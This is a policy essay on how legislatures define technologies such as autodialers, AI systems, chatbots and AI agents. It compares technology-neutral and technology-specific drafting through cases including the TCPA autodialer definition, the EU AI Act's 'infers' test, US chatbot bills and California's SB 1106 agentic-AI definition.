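| New York City, Local Law 144 | Applies | Depends on the weight she gives the ranking |
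| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Applies | Still applies if the ranking affects the outcome |
| California, SB 947's reliance rules: applicants | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| California, SB 947's reliance rules: 20 dismissals | Firm breaks the law | Lawful if she corroborates each dismissal and the firm gives notice |

### The argument for rewarding human involvement

Limiting a law to decisions that no human makes can encourage firms to keep people involved. Exempting decisions that a person really makes gives a firm a reason to pay a manager for 25 hours of reading applications. The firm would have less reason to do so if it owed the same duties whether or not anyone read them. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, made a related argument for human control, saying in a statement from his office that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". A named reviewer also gives a dismissed worker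 somebody to question, and SB 947 requires the employer's notice to include a human contact.

At $40 an hour, reading all the files costs the firm $1,000 and approving the list costs about $1.33, so if either earns the exemption, the firm will probably just approve the list. A law can forbid this by requiring meaningful human involvement, but enforcing that requirement depends on a regulator finding out how long the manager spent on the review. New York City's regulator found one breach in a group of companies where state auditors suspected at least 17.

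SB 947 avoids part of this problem by requiring employers that rely primarily on software to obtain human corroboration. This works reasonably well for dismissals, because an employer usually makes few of them and already has other evidence about the employee. Extending the requirement to hiring would cost employers more, because every vacancy leads to far more rejections than hires.

Colorado's approach reserves reviewers' time for people who ask for a review, but some applicants who would benefit won't ask. The law also gives a firm little incentive to review applications carefully before it decides. The manager who reads all 500 files may still owe explanations to the people she rejects, because the agent's ranking helped her decide. A firm that expects to send those explanations either way may decide to skip the 25 hours of reading.

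## The debate over technology-neutral drafting

Lawmakers who regret naming a mechanism in a statute usually turn to technology-neutral drafting, which means writing rules that do not depend on or favour a particular technology. The standard example is the American copyright statute of 1976, which protects works in "any tangible medium of expression, now known or later developed" and so applied to compact discs without amendment. The autodialer definition is close to the opposite extreme, and its thirty-five years in use are a good test of whether neutral wording would have worked better.

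### Three meanings of neutrality

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that supporters of neutrality use the term "in a number of divergent senses". Some mean equal treatment, such as the same limit on unsolicited faxes and emails. Others mean equal effects, which can require different rules. As Bennett Moses (2007) suggests in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a law meant to spare everyone the same trouble might restrict faxes more tightly than emails, because an unwanted fax uses the recipient's paper and ink.

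Legislators often want wording that lasts, which is a different goal from treating existing technologies alike. In 1991, Congress could have treated every fax machine on the market alike and still written a definition that did not fit online fax services. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, considers neutrality most relevant to the work of legislators. On this view, they should write about technology generally enough for a law to last, but not so generally that people can't tell what it requires.

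These meanings are easy to confuse. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, calls the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system both "future-proof" and technology neutral, because it depends on what a system can do and covers language models as well as older rule-based AI. That coverage shows that the definition treats existing kinds of AI equally, but it is only weak evidence that the wording will last. The belief that general wording doesn't age can fairly be called a dogma, to borrow a word from Marco Almada's *Two Dogmas of Technology-Neutral Regulation* (2024), which Ludvigsen cites.

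### The case for neutral wording

In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, the law professor Paul Ohm (2010) collected the arguments for neutrality in order to answer them. The main example came from a 1978 statute on foreign intelligence. American agencies listening to a foreigner abroad faced almost no legal hurdles if the call went by satellite, but significant ones if it went by cable. When telephone companies moved their traffic to cheaper fibre-optic cable, more calls came under the stricter rules, although nobody had decided that those callers deserved more protection.

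Officials argued that a caller's protection should not depend on which equipment a telephone company used. They also said Congress could not predict changes in telecommunications and should not have to rewrite the statute every generation. Congress largely removed the distinction in 2007 and 2008.

The argument about equipment applies easily to the autodialer, since a person who gets an unwanted call doesn't care how the caller obtained the number. Ohm answers that lawmakers should treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently, and that a neutrality principle adds nothing to this comparison. Whether a dialer generates numbers or takes them from a customer list matters if the aim is to keep emergency lines free, but much less if the aim is to stop nuisance calls.

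Ohm also thought that enthusiasm for neutrality had made Congress careless about the facts. Officials said that in 1978 almost all transoceanic calls went by satellite. David Kris, later a senior Justice Department official, replied that satellites and cables had both carried many of them. If he was right, Congress may have distinguished between the two on purpose.

### How general the wording should be

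Bennett Moses uses the example of a law on car brakes to show why it is hard to draft wording that lasts. A legislature could require anti-lock brakes, or it could require every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road, which would be fairer to other braking systems. The second rule would still be unfair to an imaginary car that has poor brakes but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A drafter who kept moving towards the law's ultimate goal would end up with "All must act so as to preserve human life", which gives a car maker no useful guidance.

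A drafter could have done the same with the autodialer definition:

| Equipment or conduct the law might cover | Predictive dialer calling from a list | Facebook's misdirected login alerts | Phone owner texting a party invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Equipment that contacts numbers no person has individually chosen | Covered | Covered | Not covered if she picks each guest |
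| Any automatic device or process for contacting people | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Disturbing people without good reason | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

The wording in the second row would have prevented callers from avoiding the statute by buying lists, and the FCC would not have needed to stretch the definition in 2003. But it would also have covered pharmacies' automatic reminders and banks' fraud alerts. Many recipients of those messages had given the business their number, which the FCC treats as consent to informational calls, so the broader coverage might have been tolerable. Someone like Noah Duguid, who received messages meant for somebody else, is a harder case. Facebook would have owed him $500 for each message, which seems harsh for the first alert but less so for those sent after he had tried to stop them.

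The wording in the third row might have seemed safe in 1991, when few individuals owned equipment that could place calls automatically. Once most adults carried smartphones, it would have raised the objection that the Supreme Court accepted in *Duguid*, that the definition would cover ordinary phones.

Bennett Moses identifies four legal problems that technological change can cause. New conduct may need a law of its own, existing law may be unclear when applied to it, a rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for the rule may disappear. The last two can arise even if the drafter made no mistake. To protect open grazing, some American states once let farmers recover for damage by wandering cattle only if they had fenced their land. After barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers could enclose large areas, and the rule no longer kept the range open.

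Bennett Moses therefore looks beyond the wording of statutes to agencies, courts and law reform bodies, which can adjust the law as technology changes. The FCC tried to adjust the law on autodialers this way, but it could not change the words of the statute.

### Laws that lapse when technology changes

Ohm prefers surveillance laws that name a technology, partly because they stop applying when people switch to a different technology. He calls this a technology sunset, after the sunset clauses that end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, the Pen Register Act of 1986 governed devices that identify the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. That wording still covered cordless and mobile phones, but it didn't fit the internet. The Justice Department asked for broader wording several times, and Congress refused until 2001.

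Ohm considered the timing close to ideal. The share of American households with internet access had risen from 18 per cent in 1997 to 41.5 per cent in 2000, so Congress had something substantial to discuss. A four-year sunset would have forced a pointless debate in 1990. A ten-year sunset would have expired in 1996, when it was too early to judge the internet, and again in 2006, when it was rather late.

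His example of a neutral law that was extended too far is a 1994 statute requiring telecommunications carriers to make their networks easy for the government to wiretap. Congress was thinking mainly of digital telephone networks but wrote "equipment, facilities, or services". In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband and internet telephone providers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the extension. The same court set aside the FCC's similar extension of the autodialer definition, which rested on much narrower statutory language.

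The autodialer definition does not fit Ohm's theory that legislators will revisit a law once it lapses. The FCC's decision to stretch the definition in 2003 reduced the pressure on Congress to act. Congress amended the TCPA in 2015, to exempt some debt-collection calls, and in 2019, when the TRACED Act strengthened enforcement against robocalls, but it left the definition alone both times. *Duguid* ended the FCC's workaround in April 2021, and more than five years later Congress still has not changed the definition.

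The difference probably lies in who is harmed when a law becomes outdated. When "numbers dialed" stopped fitting, the Justice Department lacked clear authority to monitor internet traffic, and it had the staff and the motive to keep asking for it. When the autodialer definition stopped fitting, telemarketers gained, while the millions of people harmed each suffered a small annoyance and had little reason to organise. Florida's legislature acted within months of *Duguid* but narrowed its new law two years later, after businesses began facing class actions.

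Ohm also expected constitutional law and telephone companies' fear of lawsuits to prevent the worst abuses after a surveillance law lapsed. People who receive unwanted texts have less protection of this kind. However, Ohm was writing only about surveillance, where he wanted Congress to check the executive, and he also warned against treating technology-specific drafting as a general principle.

Ohm's advice on how specific a statute should be is useful beyond surveillance law. In 2002 Congress required reports on an FBI internet-monitoring tool, which it identified by name and model number, DCS-1000. Ohm thought this was far too narrow and "software" would be far too broad. He suggested "packet-capture device", which is one or two steps more general than the model number. By that standard, "random or sequential number generator" was probably too specific, since it names one component. "Equipment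 that dials numbers in bulk" might have lasted longer, though courts would have had to decide how many numbers counted as bulk.

### Greenberg's objections and Linford's reply

Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) argues that neutral drafting has served copyright badly. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford 2016), a reply to Greenberg, groups the objections into four problems. First, Congress cannot predict the cost of applying old duties to new inventions. Second, general wording is broad and its limits are uncertain, and legislators put off updating it because they think it can adapt without amendment. Third, judges may disagree about whether to examine how a device works or what it delivers. Fourth, neutrality can favour established businesses, because newcomers have to follow rules designed around older products.

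Greenberg would list the technologies that copyright covers and let an agency decide whether a new one is equivalent. For most inventions outside the list, copyright owners would receive a fee set by the agency but could not shut the inventions down.

Linford accepts much of the criticism but doubts that listing specific technologies would solve the problem. A ban on skateboards in a park looks clearer than a ban on vehicles, but a court might still have to decide whether it covers a Segway. If a law listed many technologies, courts would face the same question about each one. The autodialer definition supports Linford's view, because it was highly specific, yet judges spent years disagreeing about the words "capacity", "using" and "number".

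Greenberg's point about prediction is harder to answer. Congress set damages of $500 a call with telemarketers in mind and could not have foreseen the effect once ordinary people owned smartphones. A version of Greenberg's compromise might have helped. Callers using new systems could have owed a modest duty, such as obeying a request to stop, until the FCC decided whether to treat those systems as autodialers. Marina Soliman, who received a text from Subway after replying "STOP", could then have sued without having to prove anything about a number generator.

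### Rules and standards

This debate resembles an older one about rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what drivers may do, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether the driver met it. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice largely as a question of when someone pays to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of that work when they write a rule, whereas a standard leaves more of it to courts in each case and to firms, which pay for advice before they act.

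Suppose it would cost the FCC $1 million to research and write a precise test for dialling equipment, and each firm would then need $200 of legal advice. A general test would cost only $100,000 to write, but each firm would need $2,000 of advice. The two tests cost the same in total if 500 firms need advice. With 5,000 firms, the precise test costs $2 million and the general one $10.1 million. With 50 firms, the general test is cheaper, at $200,000 compared with $1.01 million.

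Automated calling is common enough to favour a precise test, as long as someone keeps it up to date. The advantage would shrink if the FCC had to repeat the research every three years, but without updates, firms and consumers would pay for lawsuits over obsolete wording, as they did with the autodialer definition.

A general test also burdens some parties more than others. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that small companies can easily understand an order to install a particular component, but may have to guess which equipment will achieve a required result. Some regulators therefore give examples of technologies that qualify. Ohm sees a benefit in unclear law when it makes government lawyers hesitate before approving new surveillance. Such hesitation is less desirable when it leads a clinic to stop sending appointment reminders because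 each one might cost it $500.

Koops suggests combining the two approaches by putting abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically. An American legislature that wants an agency to supply the concrete rules should now say so in the statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended default deference to agencies but accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. The TCPA does not expressly give the FCC that power over the autodialer definition.

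### A trigger and a set of antennas

Two Supreme Court cases show how much a drafter's choice of words can matter. *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) concerned bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth so that its trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's stationary finger. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". After a gunman used bump stocks in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, the federal firearms agency reversed its earlier position and classified them as machine guns.

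The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, using diagrams of a trigger's internal parts, explained that the trigger must reset and release the hammer again for every shot. Each shot therefore needs a separate function of the trigger, even though the finger stays still. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter must keep pushing it forward with the other hand. Justice Sotomayor's dissent focused on the shooter, who starts continuous fire with one action and keeps pushing the rifle forward.

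As in *Duguid*, an agency had tried to extend a description of a mechanism to a newer device with similar effects. The decision also shows how little human effort may defeat a requirement that something happen automatically. Justice Alito wrote that Congress could amend the law, but a Senate attempt to pass a ban days later failed when one senator objected.

In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Court gave little weight to the mechanism. Aereo captured broadcast television with thousands of tiny antennas and sent it to subscribers over the internet. Each viewer had a separate antenna and received a separate transmission, so Aereo argued that it was not performing the programmes publicly and needed no permission from copyright owners. Linford explains that Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six justices, stressed that Aereo had the same commercial aims as a cable company and gave viewers effectively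 the same experience. Justice Scalia, dissenting, concluded from the system's structure that the subscribers were transmitting the programmes.

The statutes partly explain the different results. The copyright statute covers performances "by means of any device or process", and Congress wrote it partly to reverse earlier decisions in favour of cable companies. Breyer could rely on that general wording and a clear comparison with cable, whereas the firearms law named a part of the gun. The judges' attitudes also mattered, but they don't fully explain the results. Sotomayor joined Breyer in *Aereo* and dissented in *Cargill*, but she also wrote *Duguid*, which enforced the requirement of a number generator.

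A drafter who names a component should expect judges to examine that component and manufacturers to design around it. Congress could have defined a machine gun by its rate of fire, which would have covered bump stocks, but it would then have had to decide how to treat shooters who can fire at a similar rate without an accessory.

Relying on resemblance creates different problems. The Supreme Court decided that Aereo was similar enough to a cable system to need permission to retransmit broadcasts, so Aereo asked to use the licence that lets cable companies do this for a fixed fee. The Copyright Office refused to treat it as a cable system, a trial court agreed, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy five months after the Supreme Court's decision. If lawmakers want to treat a new system like an old one, they should specify which of the old system's duties and permissions apply.

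### Regulating conduct instead of robots

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that nobody, including the experts, has produced a decent definition of robots or AI. They think technical progress is making it harder to tell robots from people and from simpler machines. Laws written for one target have already affected others, and they warn readers that "certain laws might already treat you as [a robot]". They cite California's bot law as one example of a definition that is too broad.

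Casey and Lemley first recommend that lawmakers restrict conduct regardless of who or what engages in it. If the law must identify robots, they want courts to do so case by case, and they offer six functional criteria to help. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

American telephone law gives some support to advocates of technology-neutral drafting. The do-not-call rules and the limit on abandoned calls did not need rewriting when callers switched from number generators to lists, and both can apply to an AI agent. But neither stops calls to a person about someone else's debt. A rule against calling any mobile phone without consent would stop them, but it would also cover ordinary private calls. To exclude those, a legislature would have to add a limit based on the caller's purpose or the number of calls.

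Descriptions of conduct can also become outdated. "Telephone call" describes what a caller does, but the court in *Steidinger* read it to exclude texts, much as the description of a machine excluded newer dialers.

Some legal duties require a definition of the technology they cover. For example, a law cannot require callers to disclose that they are using AI unless it gives them some way to know what counts as AI. In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett agrees that lawmakers should avoid the general term, but he would define particular sources of risk, such as facial recognition or a system's ability to act physically on its surroundings. These narrower definitions are easier to apply, although a drafter could still choose a feature that soon goes out of use.

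Case-by-case decisions also come too late for a firm that needs to know its duties before it makes a thousand calls. Casey and Lemley's temporary definitions would help such a firm, but only if regulators can write and replace them quickly. The FCC proposed a definition of "AI-generated call" in August 2024 and has apparently not adopted it.

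## 2024 to 2026: new definitions of AI systems, chatbots and agents

The most widely copied legal definition of AI comes from the OECD, and it names no component as specific as a number generator. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's. It also found that the OECD's revisions made the definition's ambiguities worse, especially about where an AI model ends and an AI system begins. Laws that copied the wording therefore have the same ambiguities.

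The 2019 version of the definition describes a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The 2023 version adds that the system "infers" how to generate its outputs. The EU AI Act and California's general definition of AI both use "infers", but MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* (2025) reports that most American state bills follow the 2019 wording almost exactly.

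Without "infers", the definition covers a lot of ordinary software. A heating controller that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's is a machine that makes a prediction and influences a real environment. The Utah Legislature's *HB0320* (2026) defines AI in much the same way. That bill concerns a state programme that lets firms ask for relief from existing rules while they try out AI. An overly broad definition there mostly lets more firms apply, but the same wording would be a serious problem in a statute with damages of $500 per use.

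Some states list exempt products to narrow definitions that would otherwise cover too much software. According to MultiState, Colorado's 2024 law exempted calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and robocall filters, among others, and legislators elsewhere used the list as a template. The EU relies mainly on the word "infers" in its definition to exclude ordinary software.

### What "infers" means in the EU AI Act

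The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) splits the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. Every computer program is machine-based. A system can have enough autonomy even if a person types in the input, as long as it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Under the Act, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that never adapts can still qualify. Its objectives can be implicit, and its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as long as they can influence a physical or virtual environment. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition".

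The Commission decides whether a system infers by looking at how people built it, because almost any program infers in the loose, everyday sense of drawing a conclusion. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, names two types of technique that count. One is machine learning, in which software learns from data how to achieve an objective. The other is reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

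A spam filter that learned to recognise spam from thousands of labelled emails is covered, but one that blocks any email containing a word from an employee's list of fifty forbidden words is probably excluded.

Suppose the insulation firm wants to decide which homeowners to call first. A manager writes five rules from experience, beginning with houses built before 1930. A colleague runs a learning program on 10,000 past sales, and it produces the same five rules. Both versions rank every homeowner identically, but only the second is likely to be an AI system under the Act. An investigator who saw only the rankings could not tell which program the Act covered. The definition therefore contains a mechanism test, although it covers many techniques and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls it "functional" and "technology-neutral".

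One reason for the distinction is that a learned rule may rest on a pattern that nobody chose or noticed, while the manager can explain why she put old houses first. That reason is much weaker when anyone can read the learned rules, as they can here.

The result of the test can also depend on a minor part of a system. The Commission gives speech recognition as an example of machine learning, so a scripted telephone menu that recognizes a spoken "yes" may contain an AI system. A menu operated by keypad probably doesn't, even if it plays the same recording.

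### The software that the Commission leaves out

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system began to apply on 2 February 2025. The Commission published draft guidelines on the definition four days later (Regulation Tomorrow, *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act*, 2025) and the final version in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

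Some of the exclusions are easy to accept. A database that finds everyone who bought a product last month follows instructions and infers nothing. The same is true of a spreadsheet without AI features, or a dashboard that charts sales without recommending how to improve them.

The Commission admits that other excluded systems do infer. It excludes software that predicts a share price from its historical average because the software's performance is so basic, although this may technically count as machine learning. It also excludes machine learning that only speeds up an established calculation, such as allocating a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system does no more than "basic data processing". That is an odd test for a definition that is supposed to last, since every successful technique eventually becomes old. The Commission presumably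 doesn't intend to exclude language models once they have been used for decades, but it doesn't explain why age should matter for one technique and not another.

The treatment of chess programs is harder to defend. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as inference, but excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which is a method of searching through possible moves. The civil liberties group ICCL complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the draft would not help the people who had to apply the definition. In the final guidelines, the Commission still tells readers to judge each system by its "specific architecture and functionality", so how a system is built is explicitly part of the test.

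Mistakes in applying the definition matter less than they did with the autodialer. The definition is only the first test for whether the Act imposes duties, and the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will have none. Wrongly including the heating controller would therefore probably have no consequences for its maker. Excluding software can matter more. If an employer's staff write a points table for job applications and ordinary software applies it, the Act's duties for recruitment systems may not apply, although a learned system that rejected the same people would be covered. The rejected applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR's article on automated decisions, which applies whether or not AI is used.

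### Agents under a law that does not name them

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues describe this as deliberate, because the legislature wanted to regulate AI systems without updating the definition for each new architecture. They argue that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks permission for each action and one that never asks. An agent that sends emails or changes a database influences its environment.

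A firm's duties then depend on where the agent works, which outside actions it takes and whose rights they affect. If the insulation firm's agent answers customers' questions, the main duty under the Act is to disclose the use of AI. If the firm uses the same software to rank job applications, the software becomes a high-risk system with far heavier duties. The firm can't avoid these duties by calling the product an assistant or changing how the software plans its work.

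The legislature did not have to rewrite the EU AI Act's definition to cover agents, but the Act's duties do not necessarily fit them. According to Nannini and colleagues, as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and described its thinking on them as "only preliminary" on its help page. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the technical standards then in preparation would probably not fully address agents' risks. Nannini and colleagues themselves argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. Some agents the Act covers may therefore have no lawful way to operate.

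Osmond and Jego, who compared eleven laws and policy frameworks, object to the general approach. They argue that those which ignore technical mechanisms will "create safe harbours" for the design decisions that determine whether an agent causes harm. For example, one firm might give its agent the password to a customer database, while another routes every request through separate software that checks it. A law that regulates both simply as AI systems may not address the first firm's decision to give its agent the password.

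This is a good argument for duties that deal with design, but a weaker one for putting design into the definition, because a law could cover AI systems generally and then require any firm whose system can alter records to limit the system's access.

### Chatbots and the scripted decision tree

American legislators have been more willing to define particular products. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, sorts state and federal bills by how they define a chatbot. The broadest definition, used in bills in Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts, covers any automated system that simulates conversation. Bills in states including Maine and New York add that the system must use AI, and some of these specify generative AI. A third definition, used in Iowa and in the federal GUARD Act, requires a system to accept open-ended input and generate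 "non-predetermined" content.

Gluck and Fryc note that the broadest definition may cover scripted decision trees. On a council's website, for instance, a resident might click "missed bin collection" and choose a day, and the software displays a reply an employee wrote in advance. A slightly more advanced version lets her type the problem in her own words and uses a learned classifier to select one of 200 stored replies, whereas a generative system writes a new reply.

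| Definition of a chatbot | Buttons and a decision tree | Classifier that picks a stored reply | System that writes each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates conversation | May be covered | Covered | Covered |
| Simulates conversation using AI | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Simulates conversation using generative AI | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Accepts open-ended input and generates non-predetermined content | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, unless it is limited to narrow topics |

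Whether a law should cover the council's stored replies depends on the duty it imposes. A broad definition makes sense if the law requires a website to say that no person is replying, because both stored and generated replies could mislead the resident, and the council would only have to add one line of text. But for a duty to test for dangerous replies to distressed teenagers, the council would gain nothing from testing its 200 messages about bins, which its staff have already read.

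Most bills that use the third definition exclude systems limited to "contextualized replies" on narrow topics, which might exempt the insulation firm's chatbot if it discusses only insulation. But a generative system can produce replies on other subjects, so a court would have to decide whether "limited" describes the firm's instructions or what the system will actually discuss.

The term "non-predetermined" also leaves a gap. A firm could have a language model write 50,000 replies in advance and use ordinary software to choose among them. The firm could then argue that the content was predetermined because every reply existed before the conversation began, even if no employee had read the replies. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a person to write or approve the replies, but they would then have to decide how carefully that person must read them.

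Some bills depend less on how the system produces its words. The Utah and Nebraska versions of one approach cover chatbots that give human-like responses, are likely to be used by minors and have at least a million monthly users. A New York model defines "companion" chatbots by behaviour, such as remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's test is whether the system can simulate a social relationship, and the GUARD Act's is whether the developer designed or marketed it to do so. A parent could check most of the behaviour in the New York model by using the chatbot for a week, but would find it harder to prove what a developer intended.

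Some of these approaches have become law. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Washington enacted HB 2225, which Gluck and Fryc list under the New York model. Nebraska's governor signed LB 1185 on 17 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Gluck and Fryc say the bill covers chatbots open to the general public but excludes many products, including business tools, narrow-topic tools and voice assistants. It should take effect in July 2027. Exclusions based on product type will need care because firms keep adding general conversation to single-purpose products.

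### California's attempt to define agentic AI

California came closest to giving agents their own statutory definition. On 11 June 2026 Senator Christopher Cabaldon amended a bill, SB 1106, to define "agentic artificial intelligence". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026) sets out the definition, which covers "stochastic" AI with three capabilities. Stochastic means that chance affects the output, as when a language model samples its next token.

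To count as agentic, a system had to have three capabilities. It had to be able to pursue multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them. It had to be able to act, for example by running code, making purchases or opening accounts that require a login. It also had to be capable of "egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or its user. Network egress means sending data out of a network, and a shell is a program through which a user or another program gives commands to an operating system.

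The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, supported the bill on condition that Cabaldon changed the definition. It first objected to the word "stochastic", which describes today's language models but not every agent. Companies already sell other kinds of agents and are exploring hybrids, so the definition would exempt some systems that posed equal or greater risks. An enforcement agency would also have to prove how stochastic a system was. The insulation firm could turn off sampling by setting its model's temperature to zero, with little noticeable difference for its customers, and argue that its agent was no longer stochastic.

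CAIDP also objected to requiring all three capabilities. Suppose a bank's agent decides which customers' accounts to freeze and then freezes them, without leaving the bank's network. It plans and acts, and its mistakes could leave people unable to pay their rent, but the bank could argue that the agent lacks the third capability. Finally, CAIDP objected that details such as network egress and purchases were too narrow or would soon become outdated.

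CAIDP's own proposal replaced "all" with "or", so that any one of three descriptions would be enough. One of them was simply carrying out tasks or using external tools. But the proposal also added a new architectural requirement, "multiple coordinated AI agents", which would exclude a single agent that planned and booked a whole holiday.

The committee's staff agreed that the June definition was "neither simple nor broad". They thought firms and courts should not have to answer highly technical questions to find out whether a law applies, and that a definition would last longer if it described a system's behaviour rather than its inner workings. They also favoured starting with a broad definition of an agent because other statutes might borrow it, and they expected that narrowing it for a particular law would be easier than expanding it later. California's general definition of AI had taken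 effect only eighteen months earlier and already appeared in thirteen sections of state law.

Telephone law supports them on that point, since Congress has never expanded the autodialer definition, while Florida soon narrowed its own. But Florida's broad wording led to class actions before the state narrowed it, so a broad initial definition is safer in a law that imposes few duties. SB 1106 was a bill of this kind. It would have required the state's emergency office to include agents in its recommendations about threats to infrastructure. After the committee's changes, it would also have required the Department of Technology to list the agents that state agencies used.

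### The July text

The committee voted 12–0 on 1 July for a new definition that Cabaldon supplied. The amended bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), drops the word "stochastic". It defines an agentic system as an AI system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing or delegating the work, adjust its behaviour according to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and act in the world. The bill gives running code and making purchases only as examples of acting. Another example, "operating outside its own", is missing its final noun.

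This version would cover the bank's agent regardless of its temperature setting. It still depends partly on mechanism, because an agentic system must be an AI system, and California's definition of AI requires the system to "infer" how to generate outputs.

The reference to consent also adds something close to a no-human condition. If the insulation firm makes its agent ask a manager before every booking, it could say that the agent waits for consent and is therefore not agentic. An opponent could answer that the definition depends on what the system "can" do, and that the firm could turn off the approval step in a minute. Courts argued for years over the same issue when interpreting the word "capacity" in the autodialer definition.

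The July text also kept an exclusion for a system that both "only responds to direct prompts" from the user and "lacks network egress or shell access". The exclusion is almost unnecessary, because a system that meets the first condition does not independently divide up work and adjust its approach without waiting for instructions.

An unnecessary exclusion can still cause disputes, because judges try to give every part of a statute some purpose. A chatbot that only answers questions but can search the web does not qualify for the exclusion, because searching requires network egress. If a later law borrowed the definition, a plaintiff could argue that the legislature must have considered such chatbots agentic, or it would not have needed to mention network access. The main definition suggests otherwise, and a court should probably follow it, but deleting the network condition would have avoided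 the argument.

The California Assembly Appropriations Committee held SB 1106 on 13 August without stating a reason, according to its *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), and the bill went no further. The Senate had passed the bill 39–0 on 19 May, when it still concerned companies that trade in personal data, according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026). That vote is therefore not evidence of support for either definition. The 12–0 committee vote is better evidence, although it came from one committee considering a bill with no registered opponents. The following month, California enacted SB 1159, which mentions "autonomous agents" without defining them.

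### Single agents, groups of agents and degrees of autonomy

CAIDP's requirement of several agents resembles a distinction the OECD had drawn in February 2026 between AI agents and agentic AI. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares existing definitions to find the features they share. According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, on the OECD's website, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods, with minimal supervision.

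The distinction is useful for describing research, but it would make a poor legal boundary. If the insulation firm uses one agent to find homeowners, call them and book their surveys, it has an AI agent. It may have agentic AI if it splits those jobs among three agents and adds a fourth to coordinate them, even though the homeowners would receive the same calls. A firm could choose whichever arrangement carried fewer legal duties, much as the companies that served a beauty salon once divided an autodialer's work between them. The OECD did not propose the distinction as a test of liability, and the staff of the California committee used the OECD's findings to suggest a definition that covered "one or more agents".

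Singapore has avoided setting a fixed boundary on what counts as an agent. In January 2026 it launched guidance for organisations that use agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and it revised the guidance in May and June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no consensus" on what an agent is. It focuses on agents built on generative models, but notes that others make decisions with fixed rules and that most agents in businesses combine some fixed rules with some autonomy.

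The framework describes an agent by its action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends mainly on its tools and permissions. An agent that can only read the firm's calendar has a smaller action-space than one that can also change bookings or take payments. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved. It ranges from a person approving every action to the agent working alone, where someone may audit the results later.

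Treating autonomy as a matter of degree suits the insulation firm, whose agent can book surveys alone but needs approval for discounts. The action-space is also fairly easy to check, because a regulator can read a list of permissions without understanding the model. However, a scale does not specify where a firm's duties start. Guidance can leave that to the organisation's judgement, but a statute with penalties would need a set threshold.

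China's definition is closer to a legal one, although it appears in a policy document rather than a statute. Three government bodies issued the document in May 2026. It describes agents as systems with autonomous capabilities for "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in Sinocism's translation. The definition doesn't require a generative model or randomness. If all five capabilities are necessary, though, a firm could dispute whether an agent that retains no information after each task has "memory". Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document implements a government programme to promote and standardise agents.

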